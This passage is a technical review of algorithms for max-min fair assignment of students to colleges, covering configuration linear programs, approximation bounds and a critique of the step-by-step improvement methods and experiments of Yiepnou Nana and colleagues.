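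If no student has a negative value, this utility is monotone, meaning that an extra student never lowers it. It is also submodular, meaning that a new student's contribution never rises as the group grows. While a college has free places, a new student adds her full value. Once it is full, she adds only the amount by which her value exceeds that of the weakest student it counts, or nothing if she is weaker, and the lowest counted value never falls as more students join.

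The max-min value also stays the same. Any permitted assignment gives the colleges the same utilities under the new definition. Conversely, if the planner sends a college more than $q_c$ students, the college can keep its best $q_c$ and leave the others without a place, which doesn't change its utility. Any result for submodular utilities without quotas therefore covers additive utilities with quotas.

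The same trick doesn't always work for colleges whose utilities are submodular to begin with. The music college with two places wants its students to together play as many instruments as possible. If it has Karin and Leo, who play five between them, Jonas adds nothing, because no pair of the three plays more than five. If it has Iris as well, Jonas adds one, because he and Iris play six. He adds more to the larger group, so the utility with the quota built in isn't submodular.

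It is still *subadditive*, meaning that no group is worth more than the combined value of its parts. If we divide a group in two, each of its best two students is in one of the parts, so the parts together are worth at least as much as those two students. This weaker condition lets the planner use some of the known results, but not the strongest ones.

### What happens when the planner splits students

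A natural way to approximate the best assignment is to solve the linear program with split students, then turn the result into a real assignment. This can fail completely. Colleges D and E, for example, both want only student 1. The linear program gives half of her to each, for a lowest utility of 5, but in any real assignment one of them gets a utility of 0.

The method works much better when no single student is worth very much to any college. Bezáková and Dani showed that, with additive utilities and no quotas, the planner can always find an assignment whose lowest utility falls short of the best possible by at most the highest value that any college puts on any student.

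A technique that David Shmoys and Éva Tardos developed for scheduling extends this to quotas. Suppose the linear program gives a college halves of four students worth 10, 8, 6 and 4, for a total of 14. The planner fills the college's places with these halves from best to worst, so the students worth 10 and 8 share the first place and those worth 6 and 4 share the second. A matching algorithm then gives each full place to one of the students who share it, without assigning any student twice. At worst the college gets the students worth 8 and 4, for a total of 12. In general, whoever gets one place is worth at least as much as anyone who shares the next, so the college can't lose more than the value of its first place.

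For large colleges that add up exam scores, this nearly solves the problem. If scores go up to 100 and the max-min value is 14,000, the planner can guarantee every college at least 13,900. In the running example, the guarantee is useless because the max-min value is 7 and student 1 is worth 10 to A. Feige points out that the challenging cases are those where a single item can be worth as much as the optimum.

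*Trusted Advice for Scheduling on Unrelated Machines* (2026) also shows that the hard part is placing the most valuable students. If the planner is told where an optimal assignment puts every student worth at least a share $\alpha$ of the max-min value, a linear program can place the rest and come within a factor of $1/(1-\alpha)$ of the optimum. If $\alpha$ is a tenth, the factor is about 1.11.

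### The configuration linear program

Nikhil Bansal and Maxim Sviridenko found a better way to split students in 2006. Their *configuration linear program* gives each college shares of whole groups. The planner fixes a level $T$ and considers only groups that fit the college's quota and are worth at least $T$ to it. If $x_{c,G}$ is the share of group $G$ that college $c$ receives, the conditions are

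$$\sum_G x_{c,G} = 1 \ \text{ for every college } c, \qquad \sum_c \sum_{G \ni s} x_{c,G} \le 1 \ \text{ for every student } s, \qquad x_{c,G} \ge 0.$$

Each college's shares add up to one complete group, and the shares of the groups containing any one student add up to at most one. The planner looks for the highest $T$ at which this is possible.

With colleges D and E, no level above zero passes, because every acceptable group contains student 1 and she can attend only one college. The earlier program did not detect this because it let a college count half of a student as half of the level.

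There are usually too many groups to list, but the planner can use prices instead. Suppose the planner puts a price on each student, and each college looks for the cheapest group worth at least $T$ to it. If these groups together cost more than all the students, level $T$ is impossible, even with shares. For D and E, a price of 1 on student 1 is enough to show this, since the colleges must spend 2 in total and the only student they want costs 1. There are good algorithms for finding the cheapest group when utilities are additive, and Bansal and Sviridenko used this approach to solve the program as accurately as desired in polynomial time.

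The configuration program can still be too optimistic. Here is a small example with four colleges, following a pattern that Feige describes.

| Student | Value | Colleges that want the student |
|---|---|---|
| First star | 2 | J, K |
| Second star | 2 | L, M |
| Student a | 1 | J, L |
| Student b | 1 | J, M |
| Student c | 1 | K, L |
| Student d | 1 | K, M |

Each college can have half of its star and half of the pair of ordinary students it wants, so the program reaches a level of 2. In a real assignment, one of J and K goes without a star, and so does one of L and M. The pairs those two colleges want always share a student, so they can't both reach 2, and the max-min value is 1.

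The *integrality gap* is the largest possible ratio between the program's level and the true max-min value. This example shows that the gap is at least 2 in the restricted case. For additive utilities in general, Bansal and Sviridenko found that it grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of colleges.

### The best known guarantees

Chen and colleagues gave the current bounds for this approach in November 2026. Their algorithm has a factor of $O(\sqrt n)$ for $n$ colleges, meaning at most a fixed multiple of $\sqrt n$. It first solves the configuration program and separates the shares in which one star satisfies a college from those that need a group of less valuable students. It then assigns the stars by a random matching, with probabilities taken from the program, and gives the other colleges groups that exclude the students already matched. These groups may overlap, so the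 algorithm resolves conflicts at random while preserving enough of each group's value.

A student's shares add up to at most 1, so one who is likely to go somewhere as a star can have only a small share in the other groups. Chen and colleagues use this to limit how much the matching harms those groups.

The result covers three kinds of utility, but the planner needs different information for each. For additive utilities, knowing each student's value is enough. For submodular ones, the planner must be able to ask what a particular group is worth to a college, which is called a *value query*. For subadditive ones, the algorithm uses *demand queries*, in which the planner sets a price for each student and asks which group gives the college the most value after subtracting the prices. An admissions office is unlikely to answer thousands of these questions. A planner who has a formula for the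 college's utility could compute the answers instead, though for some formulas this is itself hard.

For subadditive utilities, a factor of $O(\sqrt n)$ is close to the best possible. Chen and colleagues prove that, for any fixed $D$, an algorithm that makes at most $n^D$ queries can't guarantee a factor better than some fixed multiple of $\sqrt{n/\ln n}$. This holds no matter how much the algorithm computes between queries. The proof uses utilities in which a college scores a group by several additive schemes and keeps the highest score. It doesn't rule out better factors for additive or submodular utilities.

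A better factor exists for those utilities in very large markets. Chakrabarty and colleagues have an algorithm for additive utilities with a factor of $O(m^\varepsilon)$ for $m$ students, for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$ the planner chooses. It solves a linear program in phases and uses each solution to build a new problem on which the program's optimum is closer to what an actual assignment can achieve. A smaller $\varepsilon$ makes the algorithm slower, because its running time is $m$ raised to a power that grows with $1/\varepsilon$. Étienne Bamas, Sarah Morell and Lars Rohwedder later extended the guarantee to submodular utilities.

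These results are a great theoretical advance, but they guarantee little for real admissions. The theorem of Chakrabarty and colleagues requires $\varepsilon$ to be at least $9 \log\log m / \log m$, which allows $\varepsilon = 1/2$ only with more than $10^{25}$ students. The $O(\sqrt n)$ bound hides a constant. With 100 colleges of five places each and additive utilities, $\sqrt n$ alone is 10, while the one-student test guarantees a factor of 5.

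Much better factors are available in special cases. In the restricted case with additive utilities and no binding quotas, the best known polynomial-time algorithm has a factor of $4+\varepsilon$, according to *Distributed Santa Claus via Global Rounding* (2026), which credits it to Siu-Wing Cheng and Yuchen Mao. Boehmer and Huang (2026), in *Integrality Gap of 3.4 for Santa Claus*, proved that the configuration program overestimates the optimal value by a factor of at most 3.4, improving the previous bound of about 3.53.

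The proof shows that a good assignment exists but doesn't give an efficient way to find it. Suppose the configuration program reaches a level of 340. Some assignment then gives every college at least 100, but the best efficient algorithm is only guaranteed to find one that gives each about 85. The guarantee of 100 would help a planner estimate how much the worst-off college could get, perhaps to judge an assignment made by other means, but it wouldn't help the planner produce an assignment.

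If all the colleges have the same submodular utility, the planner can guarantee 0.4 of the max-min value, which is a factor of 2.5. This covers colleges that have the same number of places and add up the same exam scores. *Submodular Max-Min Allocation Under Identical Valuations* (Boehmer, 2026) gives a simple procedure that achieves this guarantee. The planner guesses the max-min value and gives each college one of the $n$ most valuable students. The planner then repeatedly makes the assignment that raises a college's utility most, skipping colleges that already have 0.4 of the guessed value. A binary search finds a suitable guess.

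The reason this works is easier to see with a target of one third of the max-min value. We can assume that no single student reaches the target alone, since a college with such a student needs no one else. A college stops receiving students once it reaches the target, so none ends up with more than two thirds of the max-min value. Suppose one college, Z, is still below the target at the end. Each student who went elsewhere added at least as much there as she would now add to Z. So if we divide the students into the $n$ groups of a max-min assignment, the groups would on average add less than two thirds of the max-min value to Z. But each group is worth at least the max-min value to Z, so Z must already have more than a third, which contradicts the assumption that it is below the target. Boehmer's proof for 0.4 needs a closer analysis of how students would have to move between the colleges.

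*Cycle Cancellation for Submodular Fractional Allocations and Applications* (Chekuri, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for the case where every student is worth at most a small share $\varepsilon$ of the max-min value to any college. The algorithm guarantees each college at least $1 - 1/e - \varepsilon$ of the max-min value, or about 63 percent when $\varepsilon$ is tiny, even if the colleges have different submodular utilities. It starts with an assignment that splits some students among colleges and looks for cycles in which colleges share students with one another. It then shifts shares around each cycle until one share reaches zero, without lowering any college's expected utility. When no cycles remain, few students are still split, and assigning each of them to a single college lowers any college's utility only slightly.

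| College utilities | Factor the planner can guarantee | Proven limit |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | $O(\sqrt n)$ or $O(m^\varepsilon)$ | 2 |
| Submodular | $O(\sqrt n)$ or $O(m^\varepsilon)$ | 2 |
| Subadditive | $O(\sqrt n)$, with demand queries | about $\sqrt{n/\ln n}$ |
| Additive, restricted case | $4+\varepsilon$ (3.4 to estimate the value) | 2 |
| Submodular, identical | 2.5 | about 1.58 |
| Submodular, every student a small part of the optimum | about 1.58 | |

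The table assumes no quotas beyond those already built into the utilities, so adding quotas can move a problem to a different row. Additive utilities in the restricted case become submodular when quotas bind, so the factors of 3.4 and $4+\varepsilon$ no longer apply.

### Which diversity utilities do these results cover?

The college that values a second physicist less than the first has a submodular utility, so the submodular results apply if its quota doesn't bind. In that case, if the class is large and no single student is decisive, the planner can guarantee nearly 63 percent of the max-min value. If the quota binds, as it does for the music college, the planner may have to rely on the weaker subadditive bound and on demand queries.

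The theorems also assume that an extra student never lowers a college's utility. A seminar that suffers from crowding violates this assumption, but the planner can restore it by letting the college ignore some of the students it receives. The college's utility is then the utility of the best group it can form from those students. If the original utility was subadditive, the new one is too, and the $O(\sqrt n)$ bound for demand queries applies.

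This doesn't help when a college's utility depends on complementary students. In the five-student example from Yiepnou Nana and colleagues, college $c_1$ lists students 4 and 5 together but neither alone. Their diversity formula therefore makes each worth nothing without the other, while the pair is worth at least 1/2. The utility isn't subadditive, so none of the guarantees in the table cover it.

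No efficient algorithm can guarantee any approximation factor for utilities of this kind unless P equals NP. The proof turns every tutor, room and hour in the timetable puzzle into a student. Each of $k$ colleges has three places and lists exactly the allowed triples. Every college can get a group from its list exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so even deciding whether the max-min value is above zero is NP-hard. An algorithm guaranteed to come within a factor of 1,000 of the best value would have to find a positive value whenever one exists, and so would solve the puzzle.

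The best assignment can also be hard to find under the Nash rule. *NP-Hardness of Approximating Nash Social Welfare with Supermodular Valuations* (2025) proves a hardness result for utilities in which a student adds at least as much to a group as to any smaller group within it.

If the colleges' lists are short, the planner can still use the integer program with a variable for each listed group, and the software may find the best assignment in reasonable time. Yiepnou Nana and colleagues instead improve an assignment step by step, and they acknowledge that the approximation bounds for submodular functions don't apply to their method.

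## How well do step-by-step improvement methods work?

A planner who can't compute the best assignment can start from an ordinary one and improve it through small changes, stopping when no permitted change helps. Yiepnou Nana and colleagues propose two methods of this kind, one deterministic and one stochastic, for colleges that value whole groups of students. In every round, the planner finds the college with the lowest utility and tries to improve its class. Such methods need little computation, but how much they improve the assignment depends on which changes they permit.

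### The deterministic method

The deterministic method begins with deferred acceptance and then repeats three steps:

1. Find the worst-off college.
2. Go through the students without a place. If the college has room, add any student who raises its utility. If it is full, try her in place of each student it holds.
3. Try exchanging each of the college's students for each student at every other college. Make the exchange if it helps the worst-off college and doesn't lower the other college's utility.

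The planner stops when exchanges start to repeat or nothing more helps the worst-off college.

In the running example, deferred acceptance gives A a utility of 19 and B a utility of 3. Everyone has a place, so only the four exchanges matter.

| A gives up | B gives up | A's new utility | B's new utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | Student 3 | 13 | 5 |
| Student 1 | Student 4 | 12 | 6 |
| Student 2 | Student 3 | 14 | 4 |
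| Student 2 | Student 4 | 13 | 5 |

All four changes help B and hurt A, so the planner makes none of them. The method stops at a lowest utility of 3, although 7 is possible.

The method is limited by the condition that the other college must not lose. Every change therefore raises the colleges' total utility, so the method can remove waste but can never take something from a rich college to help a poor one. That trade distinguishes the max-min rule from the utilitarian one.

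Step-by-step methods can improve less when they start from a stable assignment. If utilities are additive, no unplaced student who would accept college B could raise B's utility, because the two would form a blocking pair, and a stable assignment has none. With set utilities, deferred acceptance may leave more waste for the method to find.

The method also can't help a college with no students unless some students are unplaced. If A had four places, all four students would go there, and B would have nobody to exchange. B would stay at 0, although the planner could give both colleges 7. This is a serious gap because a college that nobody chooses is likely to be the worst off.

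The printed algorithm differs from the method described in the text. In an exchange, the worst-off college gets its new student, but the student it gives up goes to the unassigned pool instead of to the other college. Suppose two colleges with one place each hold each other's favourite student, and each has a utility of 5 but would have 6 after an exchange. The printed update gives the first college 6 and the second 0. The second college can usually recover in the next round by taking its favourite from the pool, but another college with no students might take her first. Yiepnou Nana and colleagues presumably intended the two colleges to swap students.

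### Letting the richer college lose

A looser rule would permit any exchange that raises the lower of the two colleges' utilities. In the running example, the best exchange under this rule swaps students 1 and 4, which lifts the lowest utility from 3 to 6. Swapping students 2 and 3 then lifts it to 7, the max-min value. The planner would reach 7 here even if it chose less helpful exchanges.

*Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources* (2011) studies this rule for agents who trade goods. Suppose one agent values two goods at 3 and 12, and another values them at 5 and 7. If the first agent starts with the first good and the second agent with the other, their utilities are 3 and 7. After a swap, they are 12 and 5. The lower utility rises from 3 to 5, although the second agent loses 2 and the gap between them grows from 4 to 7. A rule that nobody may lose would block this trade, as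 would a rule that the gap must shrink.

The paper calls a deal *equitable* if it raises the lowest utility among the agents who take part. A sequence of equitable deals never returns to an earlier allocation, because each deal improves the leximin ranking of the whole allocation. If deals can involve any number of agents and goods, the sequence always ends at the max-min value. This is because moving to any allocation with a higher lowest utility would itself be an equitable deal, so the sequence could not have ended while such an allocation existed.

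Finding that one step may be as hard as solving the original problem. If a planner considers only one-for-one swaps of students, the looser rule can stop too early. Suppose colleges A and B have two places each, and four new students apply.

| | Maya | Noor | Omar | Pia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to A | 1 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Value to B | 1 | 7 | 3 | 3 |

Maya and Noor prefer college A, while Omar and Pia prefer college B, so deferred acceptance gives all four students their first choice and each college a utility of 6. If A trades Maya for Omar or Pia, B's utility falls to 4. If A trades Noor for either of them, A's utility falls to 5. No single trade raises the lower of the two colleges' utilities, but trading both Maya and Noor for Omar and Pia gives each college a utility of 8.

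Allowing exchanges of two students for two would solve this case but not larger ones. *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources* proves that for any deal that doesn't split into independent parts, however complicated, there are utilities and a starting allocation for which no sequence of equitable deals reaches the max-min value without that deal. The proof uses agents who want one or two exact bundles and value everything else at 0, much like colleges that list the exact groups of students they will accept.

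There are better results for simpler utilities. *Symmetry exploitation for Online Machine Covering with Bounded Migration* (Gálvez, Soto and Verschae, 2016) discusses sharing jobs among identical machines. This is equivalent to assigning students to colleges when a given student is worth the same to every college, utilities are additive, and there are no quotas. If an assignment can't be improved by moving a single student, its lowest utility is at least 1/1.7 of the max-min value, or about 59 percent. Allowing swaps as well as moves doesn't improve this guarantee.

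A step-by-step method can stop too early if it counts a move as an improvement only when the lowest utility rises. Suppose there are three colleges and three identical students, all at the same college. Moving one student still leaves a college with nobody, so the lowest utility stays at 0 and the method stops. Gálvez and colleagues avoid this by also counting a move as an improvement if it reduces the number of colleges tied for the lowest utility.

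More elaborate searches can do better when colleges value students differently. *Online Algorithms for the Santa Claus Problem* (2022) mentions a local-search method by Asadpour, Feige and Saberi that guarantees a quarter of the max-min value in the restricted case. However, nobody had proved that the method finishes in polynomial time.

### The stochastic method

The stochastic method starts with every college empty. In each round, the planner finds the worst-off college, draws a random sample of unplaced students, and gives the college the one who adds most to its utility. If no student in the sample would raise the college's utility, the planner looks for exchanges with other colleges. Yiepnou Nana and colleagues say this method can exchange larger groups than the deterministic one, but the printed steps, like those of the deterministic method, move only one or two students at a time.

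Without the sampling, the main step is an older procedure, GreedMax, from *Mixed Robust/Average Submodular Partitioning* (Wei, Iyer and colleagues, 2015). In the running example, both colleges start at 0, so the result depends on which goes first. If A does, it takes student 1, and B then takes students 2 and 3, giving A a utility of 10 and B a utility of 5. If B goes first, it takes student 1, A takes student 2, and B takes student 3, giving A 9 and B 6. Either way, B is now full and still the worst off. As printed, the stochastic method considers only the worst-off college, so it would never give student 4 the free place at A.

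Lowest utilities of 5 and 6 are still much better than the deterministic method's 3. The advantage comes from starting with empty colleges. No college has to give anything up, so the rule that other colleges mustn't lose does no harm.

Wei and colleagues prove that GreedMax guarantees at least $1/m$ of the max-min value when $m$ colleges have the same monotone submodular utility. If that utility is also additive and quotas don't bind, GreedMax amounts to assigning students in order from most to least valuable, each to the college that is worst off at that point. Gálvez and colleagues cite a proof that this guarantees three quarters of the max-min value, compared with 59 percent for improving an arbitrary assignment by single moves.

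GreedMax can fail completely if the colleges have different utilities. In an example like the one Wei and colleagues give, one college values two students at 1 and 0, and another values the same students at 1.1 and 1. If the second college picks first, it takes the only student the first college values, and the lowest utility is 0 when it could have been 1.

For this case they suggest a different greedy procedure, GreedSat. The planner picks a target level, counts each college's utility only up to that level, and assigns students to raise the total of these capped utilities. A binary search finds a suitable target. Because of the cap, giving more students to a college that has reached the target adds nothing to the total. With one choice of settings, the theorem guarantees that at least a quarter of the colleges get about a third of the max-min value or more. This guarantee is weak for a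 rule about the worst-off college, because it doesn't cover the other three quarters.

### What the random sampling does

The sampling comes from Sakaue (2019), *Guarantees of Stochastic Greedy Algorithms for Non-monotone Submodular Maximization with Cardinality Constraint*. The paper studies how to choose at most $k$ of $n$ items to maximise a single submodular function. An ordinary greedy method checks every remaining item before each choice, which takes nearly 24,000 checks to choose 50 items from 500. The stochastic version samples about $\frac{n}{k}\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}$ items before each choice, where $\epsilon$ is a setting between 0 and 1. In the same example, with $\epsilon = 1/2$, it samples seven items per choice, or 350 in all.

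Sampling also protects against bad choices when an extra item can lower the function's value. An item that looks good early may do damage later, and random sampling limits how likely the method is to have picked any particular one. This protection fades when $k$ is a large share of $n$. Sakaue proves that the expected result is at least

$$\frac14\left(1 - 2\cdot\frac{k-1}{n-k}\right)^2$$

of the best possible, provided $n \ge 3k$ and with a suitable $\epsilon$. For 50 choices from 500 items, this is about 15 percent, but for 50 choices from 150 it is only 0.01 percent. The remedy is to imagine enough worthless dummy items in the pool, which brings the guarantee close to a quarter for any $n$ and $k$. It holds only on average, and a single run can do arbitrarily badly.

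Yiepnou Nana and colleagues adopt the dummy items but set $k$ to the total number of places at all the colleges, which may be close to the number of students. At the settings they allow, the average number of real students in a sample is then at most about the number of unplaced students divided by $k$. If there are as many places as students, that is about one student at the start and fewer later, so picking the best student in the sample means little.

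Many samples would contain no students. The method as printed has one round per place and adds at most one student per round, so an empty sample wastes a round. By a rough calculation, more than 40 percent of students would still have no place at the end if there were as many places as students.

The exchange phase wouldn't make up for this. As printed, it requires a student already at the worst-off college to make a positive extra contribution to its class, defined as the value of the class with her added minus its current value. Because she is already in the class, the difference is always 0 and the exchange never happens. The program used in the experiments probably differed from the printed method.

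Sakaue's bounds don't apply to the matching method. Yiepnou Nana and colleagues point out that this is because the lowest college utility isn't a submodular objective and the matching constraints are more complicated than a single size limit. Wei and colleagues prove that with only two colleges, the objective is submodular if both utilities are monotone and submodular. In that case, a simple randomised procedure achieves half the max-min value on average if there are no quotas. But this doesn't extend to three colleges, and the utilities in the experiments are neither monotone nor submodular in general.

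### What the diversity formula rewards

In symbols, the diversity formula from the simulations gives a college $c$ this utility for a group $G$ on its list:

$$U_c(G) = \frac{1}{\text{rank}_c(G)} + \lambda_c\, D(G).$$

Here $D(G)$ is the share of pairs in $G$ with different backgrounds, or 1 if $G$ is a single student. The diversity weight is $\lambda_c$. Any group not on the list scores 0.

Adding a student can therefore lower a college's utility even when the college ranks the larger group higher. Suppose $\lambda_c = 1$ and the college's second choice is a single physicist, worth 1/2 + 1 = 1.5. Adding another physicist gives the college its first choice, but the pair is worth 1 + 0 = 1.

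The formula also penalises large classes, because some pairs must share a background once there are more students than backgrounds. A class of 50 with ten students from each of five backgrounds is as mixed as it can be, but 225 of its 1,225 pairs share a background, so $D(G)$ is about 0.82. This class scores below 1 unless it is among the college's five favourite groups, while any single student on the list scores above 1.

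This could make the max-min assignment absurd. If each of ten colleges lists only one student, and no two list the same one, the planner can bring every college above 1 by sending each of them one student. With 500 applicants, the other 490 would go without a place.

The lists cause a further problem for methods that move one student at a time. With 500 students, there are about 20.8 million possible groups of up to three. Even a random list of 10,000 groups would contain only about one in 2,100 of them, so adding or replacing one student would usually turn a college's listed group into an unlisted one and reduce its utility to 0. A method that rejects such steps can't reach a better group that requires one.

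### The experiments

Yiepnou Nana and colleagues tested their methods on artificial markets. Each student gets a random background and ranks the colleges that match that background first, then the others in random order. Each college gets a random specialisation, a quota and a list of acceptable groups. The main experiment has 500 students, 10 colleges, a diversity weight of 1 and 100 trials.

The experiments compared the two new methods with a basic greedy assignment without exchanges and a baseline labeled Gale–Shapley. Both new methods gave the worst-off college more than either baseline did. The stochastic method generally reached better results in fewer steps than the deterministic one, though its random sampling sometimes missed the best choice. It also achieved the higher average utility of the two, and the deterministic method did better than basic greedy.

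Both methods, as described, allow only changes that help the worst-off college without hurting the others, so it makes sense that the average rose along with the lowest utility. The results are therefore little evidence of how much total utility a planner would lose by pursuing the max-min value itself.

A larger experiment had 2,500 students and 20 colleges with up to 100 places each. The stochastic method again did best. Its lowest and average utilities were both high, and its running time was moderate. The deterministic method was slightly worse and slowed down more as the market grew. The slowdown makes sense, because if the worst-off college has 100 students and the other colleges have 1,900 in total, there can be 190,000 possible exchanges in a single round. Basic greedy was fastest but had the lowest utilities, and Gale–Shapley had a good average utility but took much longer than the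 others.

That last result is odd because the deterministic method begins by running Gale–Shapley, so it can't be faster than Gale–Shapley alone. Deferred acceptance also needs at most 50,000 applications in this market, one per student–college pair. Yiepnou Nana and colleagues describe the baseline as making no exchanges, yet they attribute a late fall in its lowest utility to its search for stability. The baseline seems to also try to resolve blocking pairs one by one, which can take a very long time when no stable assignment exists. If so, the comparison doesn't show that the new methods are faster than ordinary deferred acceptance.

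They also tried diversity weights of 0.3, 1 and 2. A higher weight raised the lowest utility under both new methods, left it unchanged under basic greedy, and sharply lowered it under Gale–Shapley. But part of the rise comes from the formula itself, since a fully mixed group in fifth place scores 0.5, 1.2 and 2.2 at the three weights even if no student moves. A fairer test would compare the share of mixed pairs in each assignment, or score all the assignments with the same weight.

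The largest gap in the experiments is that they don't compare the stochastic method with the exact optimum. The method beats two weak baselines, but it could do that whether it reaches 95 percent of the optimal max-min value or 20 percent. In small markets, the integer program for listed groups would give the optimal value for comparison.

*Optimizing the Envy Cycle Elimination Algorithm* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for a different fair-division procedure. It tests six versions on 10,000 random instances and compares each result with the highest possible minimum utility. With three agents and four to nine goods, the version with the smallest average loss has no limit on its worst-case loss. So the stochastic method could also work well in practice despite having no guarantee, but finding out would require the same kind of comparison.

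None of the four methods maximises average utility, so the experiments don't support the claim by Yiepnou Nana and colleagues that maximising it frequently leaves one or more colleges with utility near zero. The claim is plausible, but how often this happens depends on the colleges' utilities.

The experiments measure only the colleges' utilities. The model also gives each student a utility, one divided by the rank of her college, which would have been easy to report. The results also don't show how many students got a place, which matters a great deal because the formula can favour a class of only one student. The deterministic method, as printed, moves a student to the worst-off college without checking that she would accept a place there. The planned next step is a test on real admissions data, where students could refuse a place.
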